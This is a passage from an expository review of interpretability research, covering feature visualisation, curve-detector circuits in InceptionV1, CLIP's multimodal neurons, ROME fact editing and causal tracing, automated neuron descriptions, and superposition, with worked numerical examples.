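Network dissection and the 2014 study both started from existing photographs. Feature visualisation creates a new image for each unit instead. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise. A program works out how much a small change to each pixel would raise the unit's activation a(x), adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats this many times:

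x → x + η∇a(x)

∇a(x) lists the slope for each pixel, and η sets the size of the step. If a pixel's slope is 5 and η is 0.001, the pixel's value rises by 0.005 in that step. For most of their images, the three researchers maximised the activation over the unit's whole activation map rather than at a single position.

Without further limits, the result is mostly noise, made up of fine patterns that excite the unit strongly but don't occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* describes three kinds of remedy. The program can penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, though this also discourages real edges. It can shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after these changes build up. Or it can search only among images that an image generator can produce, but then it may be unclear which parts of the picture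 come from the unit and which from the generator.

Dissection gives each unit a name and a score, which lets researchers compare whole networks. A visualisation provides neither, so a person has to interpret each picture. But it needs no list of concepts, and everything in the picture is there because it raised the activation. Olah's 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* gives an example of why this matters. The photographs that activated one unit most strongly showed dogs' heads, but the unit might have been responding only to snouts, or to a type of fur found on heads. Its visualisation combined a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which suggested that the unit responded to something more like a whole head.

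A single visualisation can also mislead. For another unit, the picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several deliberately varied pictures for the unit, some had no eyes, but all showed fur. The photographs that excited the unit fitted this pattern, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Geirhos and colleagues later found more serious problems with such visualisations, but the circuits project used them as only one of several kinds of evidence.

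### Three claims about features and circuits

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set out the basis of the project in three claims, which they called deliberately speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits, which researchers can also study and understand.
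3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

The first claim is close to the idea behind unit labelling, but it allows a feature to be a combination of units. Olah and colleagues often found single units the most helpful to study. They worked mainly on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet.

The second claim goes beyond dissection, which examines each unit separately. One of their circuits recognises dogs' heads over several layers. Some units respond to heads facing left and others to heads facing right, and the two groups inhibit each other. Units in a later layer combine the two and respond to heads facing either way. If this account is right, removing a unit for one direction should mainly affect how the network classifies animals facing that way. Olah reported in the talk that removing the unit for right-facing heads and necks did make the network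 misclassify animals facing right.

Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for the third claim was anecdotal. They had found curve detectors, and units that respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a ResNet. A few such simple features had also appeared in networks trained on Places365. They thought circuit research could continue if the claim were false, but it would have to focus on a few important networks, because findings about one would not carry over to others.

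### Is a curve detector really a curve detector?

The team's most detailed example was a family of ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels and prefers a different orientation. Researchers widely accept that networks contain edge detectors but disagree about units that detect things like ears or cars, and curve detectors fall between the two. Curves are also easy to draw, which makes controlled tests possible.

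*Zoom In* lists seven kinds of evidence that these units detect curves.

| Evidence | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Images optimised to excite the units show curves |
| Photographs | Strong responses are to curves at the expected angle, and moderate ones are generally to less perfect or tilted curves |
| Drawn curves | Units fire only near the expected angle, and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners |
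| Rotated photographs | As the picture turns, one unit stops firing and the next one starts |
| Weights into the unit | The weights describe a way of detecting curves |
| Use by later units | Units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces use the output as expected |
| Weights set by hand | Units that the team built from scratch respond much like the originals |

One kind of evidence can help correct a wrong label suggested by another. Many of the photographs that most activated one unit showed clocks, so someone who had seen only those photographs might have called it a clock detector. Its visualisation and its responses to drawn curves rule out that label.

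*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined that unit over its whole range of activations. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. The groups were curves, imperfect curves, curves pointing the wrong way and images without a curve. Images that strongly activated the unit nearly always had curves at the right angle.

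However, the unit rarely fires strongly. It fires in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images that Cammarata sorted as curves would come from cases where it fired weakly or not at all. The team did not report precision and recall. Clear curves are so uncommon that labelling errors among the many weak responses could have largely determined the recall figure.

Cammarata and colleagues instead weighted each activation by its size. If a unit outputs 1 on each of 100 images and 50 on each of four others, those four contribute 200 of the total 300. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's output. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the unit misfire. When they visualised which earlier units had caused it to fire, they found faint curves in many images that Cammarata had sorted as having none.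 This check is less independent than the sorting, because some of the earlier units are themselves curve detectors and could add a curve to the visualisation that isn't in the photograph.

There is therefore very good evidence that a strong response means a curve, but the share of curves that the unit misses remains uncertain. Agrawal and colleagues had pointed out the same gap in 2014. The unit is also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move its activation by several standard deviations.

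### Why reading weights requires knowing the units

The weights in a network's first layer are easy to interpret because they apply directly to the red, green and blue values of pixels. In later layers, a weight connects one unit to another, so a weight of 0.8 from unit 12 to unit 40 can be interpreted only if one knows what both units respond to.

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare reading a circuit to working out what a program does from its compiled machine code. A programmer has to name the stored values before the instructions make sense. The circuits team used feature visualisations as names for units, because a picture is more informative than a number and easier to remember. Reading a circuit therefore depends on a form of unit labelling, and a wrong label leads to a wrong account of the circuit. Units with several meanings make this much harder.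 If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

The curve detectors show how a unit's weights can be read. Their main inputs are simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The connection from an early curve unit to a later one is a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When both units respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. The later unit therefore responds to short pieces of curve that together form a longer one.

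Suppose the grid has weights of 1 at five positions along an arc and −0.3 at the other 20. If the early unit fires with a value of 1 at exactly those five positions, the later unit receives 5. If a texture makes the early unit fire at all 25 positions, the later unit receives 5 − 6 = −1, which ReLU turns into zero. The negative weights therefore help distinguish a single curve from a repeating pattern. Early units for curves in the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc, so they suppress the later unit.

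The pattern of weights also rotates with the orientation the later unit responds to most strongly, so the team could check the same explanation against several units in the family.

To test their understanding further, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues wrote a small program that set the weights of a new network by their own rules. This involved hundreds of units over five layers, according to Olah's talk. Their paper, *Curve Circuits* (2021), reports that the resulting curve detectors approximated the originals on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. The algorithm they described is therefore enough to produce similar behaviour. The original units may also do something else, and the team did not understand the role of many of the smaller weights.

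Some of the weights they studied were approximations too. InceptionV1 often compresses a layer into fewer channels before the next large filter. The team multiplied together the weights on either side of this step, ignoring the ReLU between them. Voss and colleagues warn that multiplying weights across layers can hide important connections. For example, one unit that detects object boundaries draws on some units that respond to fine detail on the left and blur on the right, and on others that respond to the reverse. Multiplying the weights cancels the positive and negative effects of fine detail, so fine detail seems not to matter, although it strongly affects the unit in both cases.

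### From InceptionV1 to CLIP

Distill, the online journal that published the project, described the project's aim as trying to understand each of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons and its connections. In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of them "quite well", with about 80 per cent coverage in the early layers. The team relied on its own judgement, whereas dissection applies one threshold to every unit, so these figures are not comparable with dissection's counts. Olah also said that nobody yet fully understood any non-trivial network. Some units responded to surprising mixtures, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

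The team then studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found units that respond to the same subject in very different forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Multimodal neurons*, compares this unit to a human neuron that Quian Quiroga and colleagues had found to respond to Halle Berry.

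The team used feature visualisation and the photographs that activated each neuron most, and found most of the neurons in one large version of CLIP easy to interpret. A neuron with a name such as "Spider-Man" responds to several kinds of image, but they are related, unlike pictures of cats and cars.

These units also helped to explain some of CLIP's mistakes. One neuron responds to piggy banks and to the text "$$$". Adding this text to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. A neuron for the Middle East was also associated with terrorism, and another neuron fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

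CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but the team could not find a San Francisco neuron or explain the ability as a simple combination of units for "California" and "city". They suspected that CLIP stored the information along a direction or in some more complicated form. A list of interpretable units would therefore leave out some of what a network can do, even if the network had many such units.

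### What came from dissection?

Only a few links between the MIT studies and the circuits project are documented. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* compared the conflicting results on random directions from Szegedy and colleagues and from Bau and colleagues. It also reported, from experience, that random directions often seemed interpretable but less often than single units, which supported studying units first.

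Three years later, Olah and colleagues referred to "a small literature" on meaningful neurons, citing two MIT papers, the 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues and the network dissection paper. Olah's talk also cited the 2014 study as evidence for meaningful neurons, along with work on other kinds of network. Both sources listed the 2018 paper by Morcos and colleagues as sceptical. Goh and colleagues cited both MIT papers again in 2021.

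But *Zoom In* gives the most credit to Alex Mordvintsev, whose early exploration of vision models underlay "all our work understanding InceptionV1". Mordvintsev and Olah had worked together since at least 2015, when they co-wrote a Google post about images made to excite parts of a network. Feature visualisation came from this line of research, which dates back to 2009. The circuits team also used methods from neuroscience, such as testing a unit on drawn shapes and measuring how its response changes as they rotate.

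Both groups asked whether single units stand for things that people can recognise, and both looked at the images that excite a unit most. The circuits team did not build on dissection's central method, which scores units against concepts outlined in images. But they compared some of its labels with their own, and found that some early units labelled as objects seemed to detect curves or boundaries. One unit whose best match was "cat" appeared to detect whiskers pointing left. Such a label is too vague for circuit research, because researchers can make sense of the next layer's weights only if they know that the unit responds to whiskers and which way they point.

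Without the MIT studies, the circuits team would have had fewer published examples to cite in reply to the sceptics, but it would probably have used much the same tools.

### From editing image generators to editing facts

The second route is easier to document because it involves the same person, Bau, and nearly the same equation. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues investigated where a language model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle tower is in Seattle. Meng and Bau were equal first authors.

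GPT models predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Each layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues looked for the layers that mattered most to a fact by running the model three times:

1. They gave it a normal prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and recorded all its internal activations.
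2. They repeated the prompt with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so that the model usually lost the answer.
3. They kept the noise but restored the original activations at one token and layer, then measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

This procedure, causal tracing, restores one part of a damaged network, whereas ablation removes part of a working one. Meng and colleagues took the approach from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, rather than from dissection.

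Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward networks seemed to be responsible for most of this recovery, since restoring their outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

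To test this, they changed facts by editing the weights of one such layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the layer as a memory of keys and values, as Bau's method for rewriting image generators had done. The key k\* is the pattern of activations that represents "Space Needle", averaged over several contexts. The value v\* is an output that makes the model answer "Paris" while keeping its other predictions about the Space Needle as stable as possible. As before, the edit adds Λdᵀ to the old weights W₀, and d determines which keys it affects. The feed-forward layer allows an exact formula for Λ, which the program had to find by repeated adjustment in the image generators:

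Λ = (v\* − W₀k\*)/(d·k\*)

For the key k\*, the new layer outputs W₀k\* + Λ(d·k\*) = v\*, the required value. The edit should change the layer's output for typical keys as little as possible, and these keys now come from Wikipedia text. Meng and colleagues credit this way of inserting a new key-value pair to the 2020 paper on image generators.

On a test with 10,000 facts, the model edited with ROME gave the required answer in 99.8 per cent of cases, compared with 22.2 per cent before editing. Ordinary retraining of one layer did almost as well, at 99.6 per cent. ROME's advantage appeared on a second, harder test, where it applied the new fact to differently worded prompts without changing facts about other subjects. The other methods did only one of the two.

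ROME's key is a pattern across all the neurons that feed into the edited weights, and ROME does not name any neurons. It therefore continues the work on rewriting networks rather than the work on labelling individual units.

### Does finding a fact help to edit it?

ROME seemed to confirm causal tracing, because Meng and colleagues edited a layer that tracing had identified and the fact changed. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether edits worked better where tracing located the fact. They applied ROME at nine layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, using 652 facts that the model already completed correctly.

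For each fact, they restored the activations at each layer and measured what fraction of the lost probability came back. In one example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one part of the network had raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would have been (0.462 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5.

The tracing effect did not predict whether an edit would succeed. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

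These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME achieved an average of more than 96 per cent of the maximum possible change at every layer except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from failures in the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. ROME's success across layers also weakens the original argument, because if an edit works almost anywhere, its success in one layer is weak evidence that the model stored the fact there.

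Meng and colleagues had already suggested that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. Hase and colleagues found that edits also worked well outside that range. When they made the task more like causal tracing, by requiring the edit to restore the correct answer to a noisy prompt, tracing results did become related to editing success. Even then, always editing the same early or middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

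Hase and colleagues concluded that causal tracing doesn't show which layer to edit, but not that it is useless for understanding models. An edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stored it. Some researchers now use ROME without tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in language models, applies ROME to an editing library's default layer.

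Similarly, switching off 20 units in an image generator removed trees from its images, but this doesn't show that those are the best units for controlling trees.

### Describing the neurons of language models

Bau and Torralba also co-wrote *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, the paper on MILAN, a method for automatically describing units in vision networks. A year later, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) did something similar for text in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They showed GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and asked it to describe what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. They scored the description by how well these predictions matched the real activations.

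Bills and colleagues' task closely resembles MILAN's, but the people involved came from the circuits project. According to the paper's list of contributions, which doesn't mention MILAN, Nick Cammarata had the initial idea of using GPT-4 to explain neurons. Gabriel Goh, who had led the work on CLIP, was another author. MILAN came first, but similarity alone is not good evidence that Bills and colleagues took the idea from it.

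The scoring also differed from MILAN's because it was based on predicted activations. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the version of GPT-2 it had studied, but most scored poorly. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than people's. Scores improved when a more capable model wrote the descriptions or when GPT-4 revised them after looking for counterexamples.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports two stricter tests of the same descriptions. One checked whether a neuron was active for all text that fitted its description and no other text. The other checked whether changing the neuron's activation affected how the model used the concept. Even the descriptions that had seemed most reliable, judging by GPT-4's predictions, had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model used the concepts named.

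Researchers have continued to automate such descriptions and have extended them beyond single neurons. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) also covers descriptions of attention heads and of learned features that can combine many neurons.

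## Why does superposition undermine one label per unit?

A label such as "cat" works only if the unit responds to one kind of thing. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, so some units must help represent more than one. No single label, however well chosen, can describe such a unit.

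### Cats, cars and dogs in InceptionV1

The best-known polysemantic unit is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues used feature visualisation to rule out the possibility that the neuron was detecting a property common to all three, such as a pair of round, shiny spots. The images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct patterns.

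"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes a circuit that suggests how single units come to respond to unrelated things. One unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars, responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, no unit responds only to cars, and the car signal spreads over several units that mainly respond to dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs before it mixed them, so the mixture doesn't come from a failure to tell them apart.

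Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves units for more important tasks. A later layer can still recover the dog signal, as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

In a simplified example, ten units each respond with 1 to a different breed of dog, and a car raises all ten by 0.3. A later unit can recover one breed by subtracting 0.3 from that breed's unit, which leaves 0.7 for the dog and 0 for a car. Another later unit can recover cars by adding all ten responses and subtracting 1, so that a car gives 3 − 1 = 2 and a single dog gives 1 − 1 = 0. The scheme makes occasional mistakes, since two dogs of different breeds give 2 − 1 = 1, a weak false signal for a car. Labelling the ten units by their strongest responses would give ten dog breeds and no car, although the layer carries enough information to recognise cars.

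Polysemantic units also make weights hard to interpret, because a single weight connects every meaning of one unit to every meaning of the other. A weight of 0.8 from a cat-and-car unit to a truck unit might exist because car parts are evidence for trucks, but it also makes cats count as evidence for trucks. A weight of −0.8 from another unit that responds to cats can cancel this side effect, so a researcher who reads either weight alone will misunderstand it.

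### A network whose features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features in InceptionV1, so nobody can check whether they outnumber its units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by training very small networks on invented features. Olah, by then at Anthropic, was a co-author.

The input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. A number is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m hidden units, fewer than n, and then tries to restore it:

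h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the hidden units. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each of these directions, and b adds a constant to each result. Training minimises the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, or how heavily an error in it counts.

In one experiment, the network had 20 features and five hidden units, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network represented the five most important and ignored the rest. As features became sparser, it represented more than five by letting their directions overlap. The less important features began to overlap first. A version without the ReLU always represented only the top five.

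### Three features in two units

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with three features, two hidden units and b = 0. Each feature has a direction of length 1, and the three directions are at 30, 150 and 270 degrees.

| Feature | Value in unit 1 | Value in unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat face (30°) | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Car front (150°) | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Lamp (270°) | 0 | −1 |

Any two of these directions are 120 degrees apart, so their overlap is cos 120° = −0.5. WᵀW therefore has 1 on its diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. The next table shows what the network restores when features are present at full strength, with values in the order cat, car, lamp.

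| Present in the image | Before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat and car | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Cat, car and lamp | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network restores it exactly, because ReLU removes the negative interference with the other two. When two are present, both come back at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out and leave both hidden units at zero, just as an empty image does. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no later computation can then tell all three features from none.

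This arrangement works better when features rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is present in 5 per cent of images, independently of the others. If the network gave cats and cars a unit each and ignored lamps, its error would be 1 on every image with a lamp, or 0.05 on average. With the shared arrangement, exactly two features occur together in about 0.7 per cent of images, giving an error of 0.5, and all three in about 0.01 per cent, giving an error of 3. The average error is about 0.004, which is 13 times smaller than without sharing. If each feature were present in 60 per cent of images, sharing would be worse, with an average error of 0.86 compared with 0.6.

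Whether to represent a feature also depends on its importance. If each feature is present in 5 per cent of images, ignoring lamps is better when errors on lamps count less than about 5 per cent as much as errors on cats and cars.

In the trained networks, Elhage and colleagues found sharp transitions between ignoring a feature, storing it in a shared space and giving it a dimension of its own. They also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

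Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. In the example, D = 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so three features share two dimensions equally. In a network with 400 features and 30 hidden units, many features had values close to 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (opposite pairs) or 2/5 (pentagons). Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were partly specific to their toy model.

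Large layers have more room for overlapping directions. A space with 256 dimensions has at most 256 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in it typically overlap by about 1/16, so one active feature changes the reading for another by about 6 per cent of the active feature's strength. The effects of several active features partly cancel, so ten typically change the reading by about 20 per cent and a hundred by about 60. A negative b can filter out small errors of this kind, but it also weakens the true signal.

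### From shared directions to shared units

In the example, the second unit responds with +0.5 to both cat faces and car fronts. The images that activate it most would be the rare ones that show both, followed by a mixture of cats and cars, much like those for neuron 4e:55. The first unit also carries information about cars, as negative values, but its highest values all come from cats, so it would seem cleaner to someone who looked only at those.

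The choice of 30, 150 and 270 degrees was arbitrary. Rotating all three directions together leaves WᵀW unchanged, so the network would work equally well with different mixtures of features in its units. To give the units a special role, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, making it h = ReLU(Wx). With ten features and five hidden units, networks trained on frequent features had dedicated units. As the features became sparser, some units represented two features, and then more, and one network could have both dedicated and shared units. InceptionV1 also has both, since its curve detectors are dedicated and neuron 4e:55 is shared.

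That network did not really need its hidden ReLU, so the team also tried a task that requires one, outputting the absolute value of each feature. Each feature normally needs two units, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 units would be enough for 20 features. But when features were sparse enough, the network handled more than 40 features with its 40 units.

Many of these units had one main feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature, while their weaker activations were much more mixed.

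### How network dissection misses a second meaning

Network dissection is poorly suited to units that respond to several concepts, because it considers only the top 0.5 per cent of a unit's activations. Suppose cats and cars each cover 2 per cent of positions, never overlap, and have strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a unit outputs the full strength of a cat and 0.4 times the strength of a car, its top 0.5 per cent of activations are all above 0.75 and all come from cats, so the method misses the unit's response to cars.

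A quarter of the cat positions, or 0.5 per cent of all positions, have a strength above 0.75, so the threshold is 0.75. Cars never raise the unit above 0.4, so the mask contains only cats. The IoU is 0.005/0.02 = 0.25 for "cat" and 0 for "car". By the standards of 2017 the unit is an excellent cat detector, but cars account for 29 per cent of its total output.

If the unit responded equally to both, half of its mask would be on cats and half on cars. Each concept would have an IoU of 0.0025/0.0225 ≈ 0.11, well above the cut-off of 0.04. Bau and colleagues kept only the top-ranked label, so a tiny difference in scores would decide whether the unit was labelled "cat" or "car". Listing every concept above the cut-off would reveal the second meaning here, but not in the previous example.

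Mu and Andreas judged 31 per cent of units to be mixed, but that figure may be too low because they too looked only at strong activations.

### Does a wider layer have cleaner units?

If concepts share units because there are too few units, a wider layer should give more concepts their own unit. The MIT group partially tested this in 2017, five years before the toy models. They tripled the number of units in AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 to 768 and trained the network on Places365. They also removed the large layers that normally follow and connected the average of each activation map directly to the output.

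The wider layer had many more unique detectors, although the network was about half a percentage point less accurate. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors. Bau and colleagues suggested that AlexNet might be unable to separate any more concepts, or that recognising scenes might not benefit from more of them.

Superposition would predict the first increase, and also the levelling off if by then every useful concept had its own unit. But the experiment can't establish that superposition was the cause, because it changed the later layers as well as the width, and a layer with more units has more chances to match something in Broden. The team also counted how many concepts had a unit rather than how many meanings each unit had, so a wide layer could gain units with a single meaning while its other units stayed as mixed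 as before.

Kong and colleagues ran a better-controlled test in 2026, which Shi and colleagues describe in their survey. They split units into several with fewer connections each, which widened the layer but kept the number of nonzero weights the same. On tasks built from logical rules, units became less polysemantic and accuracy improved, especially where many features had shared each unit. The same change improved accuracy in convolutional networks. This supports the idea that sharing units harms performance and that extra units can reduce the harm, though an improvement in accuracy alone could have other causes.

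### Other reasons for mixed units

Superposition makes polysemantic units unavoidable, but they can also exist without it. Researchers can observe that a unit responds to both cats and cars, but to show superposition, they must also show that the layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

A layer might have few enough features to give each its own perpendicular direction, but those directions might not line up with the layer's units. With two units and two features, rotating the features by 45 degrees makes at least one unit respond to both. A researcher could undo this mixture by rotating the layer back, but no rotation can give every feature its own unit when there are more features than units. In the MIT rotation experiment, AlexNet's units matched concepts much better than random directions did. This makes a purely random arrangement unlikely in AlexNet, but it doesn't rule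 out a partial rotation.

Units can also become polysemantic by accident. Shi and colleagues summarise a study by Lecomte and colleagues of small networks with at least as many units as features. In these networks, random starting weights sometimes favour the same unit for two features, and training can then strengthen both connections instead of separating the features. Spare units would not prevent this, which is another reason widening a layer may leave some units polysemantic.

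The assumption that features are directions may also sometimes be wrong. A network could use different ranges of one unit's activation for different features, so that an activation of 1 meant one feature and an activation of 2 meant another. A sum of directions would not describe such a code.

Finally, the unit may have a single meaning that people don't recognise. Someone with no concept of "reflective surface" might think that a unit responding to lakes, mirrors and polished cars was polysemantic. For neuron 4e:55, the feature visualisations are good evidence against a single meaning. Tracing a unit's inputs can provide further evidence. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes PURE, a method that finds the separate circuits that activate a unit for different concepts and treats each circuit as a virtual unit with one meaning.

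Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained networks comes from each cause. One label is inadequate for a polysemantic unit whatever the cause, but the cause affects what could replace the label. If a layer of 256 units is only rotated, 256 better-chosen directions could describe it completely. A layer that uses superposition needs more directions than it has units, which sparse autoencoders try to provide.

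### Superposition in trained language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for direct evidence of superposition in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained simple classifiers to detect a feature from a limited number of neurons. If one neuron was enough, the feature might have its own neuron, but if the classifier needed several, the feature might be spread over them.

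Researchers tested 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many individual neurons seemed to detect one phrase almost perfectly when that phrase was compared only with others that shared one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases.

The team found three neurons in one layer that responded to "social security", but each also responded to other things, sometimes more strongly. The sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the team tested. Suppose each neuron's activation is 2 for "social security", 3 for one other phrase, which differs from neuron to neuron, and 0 for everything else. No single neuron can identify "social security", but the sum is 6 for that phrase and only 3 for each of the others.

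Phrases suit superposition because only one two-word phrase can end at a given word, so two phrases never interfere at the same position. Similarly, the toy model recovers a feature without error when it is the only one active.

A neuron's strongest examples can also be misleading. In 16 of one neuron's 20 strongest examples from 10 billion tokens, it fired on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only these would have named it after a fragment of German, but it also responded to "prime factors" and many other English phrases.

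However, the team found neurons in the middle layers that seemed to have one general meaning, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Setting a French neuron to zero in the smallest model increased the model's prediction error on French text by 8 per cent, but hardly changed its error on other languages. Gurnee and colleagues still thought it extremely difficult to prove that any neuron has only one meaning, because a random sample of text may not include examples of rarer meanings.

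These results show that a real network can store a feature across several polysemantic neurons and recover it by adding up their activations. They don't show that the network has more features than neurons, which would be the most direct proof of superposition. Needing several neurons to detect one feature doesn't prove superposition either. A network might detect athletes with a separate neuron for each sport, so a classifier would need all of those neurons even though none was polysemantic. Fong and Vedaldi found that combinations of vision units usually match concepts better than single units do, but this finding is ambiguous for the same reason.

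### Tests and challenges since 2025

Researchers still disagree about how well established superposition is. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) refers to "ample evidence" of it in trained networks. One example is the list of numbers that represents the word "tie", which is roughly a sum of directions for several meanings, including clothing and sports results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later review, calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis rather than an established fact, because polysemantic neurons can have other causes. The review's position is more accurate for neurons. The fact that "tie" is a sum of directions does not by itself show that there are more directions than dimensions.

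Adversarial attacks are one way to test the theory. If features overlap, an attacker can make small changes to many of them that add up to a large change in one. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Stevinson and colleagues that tested this in small artificial classifiers. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the study found only a correlation between attacks and overlap, so it remains unclear how much superposition contributes to attacks on ordinary networks.

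Researchers also disagree about whether networks learn to compute with more features than they have units, or only to store them. Shi and colleagues trace this dispute through three studies that share some authors. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to 100 separate features. Its error was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

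Bhagat and colleagues showed in 2026 that the experiment had accidentally mixed the features in the target, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed this mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the unmixed task. With the usual squared error, it again handled half the features and ignored the others. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the network spread each feature over five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Networks can therefore learn to compute in superposition, but whether they do depends on how training penalises errors.

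Two 2026 studies of language models cast doubt on how much superposition matters in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". When they set all but about 200 neurons to their average values, the model kept almost all of its preference for the correct verb. Circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

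This is good news for circuit research, but it doesn't show that each of those neurons has a single meaning. A neuron that helps choose verbs may respond to something unrelated in other text. Elhage and colleagues found that one of their toy models tended to assign nearly perpendicular directions to features that often occur together. A narrow task may therefore involve little interference even if the layer as a whole uses superposition.

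Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a layer using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features were near-copies of single neurons. In the late layers of Gemma language models, these near-copies accounted for 58 to 83 per cent of all feature activations, depending on model size. They were nearly absent in the early layers of one Gemma model, which is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' conclusion that early layers use more superposition.

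The neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but across the full range of activations, neurons were clearly harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues had seen this pattern of main and secondary features in their toy model. It suggests that a neuron's label is most reliable for its strongest activations.

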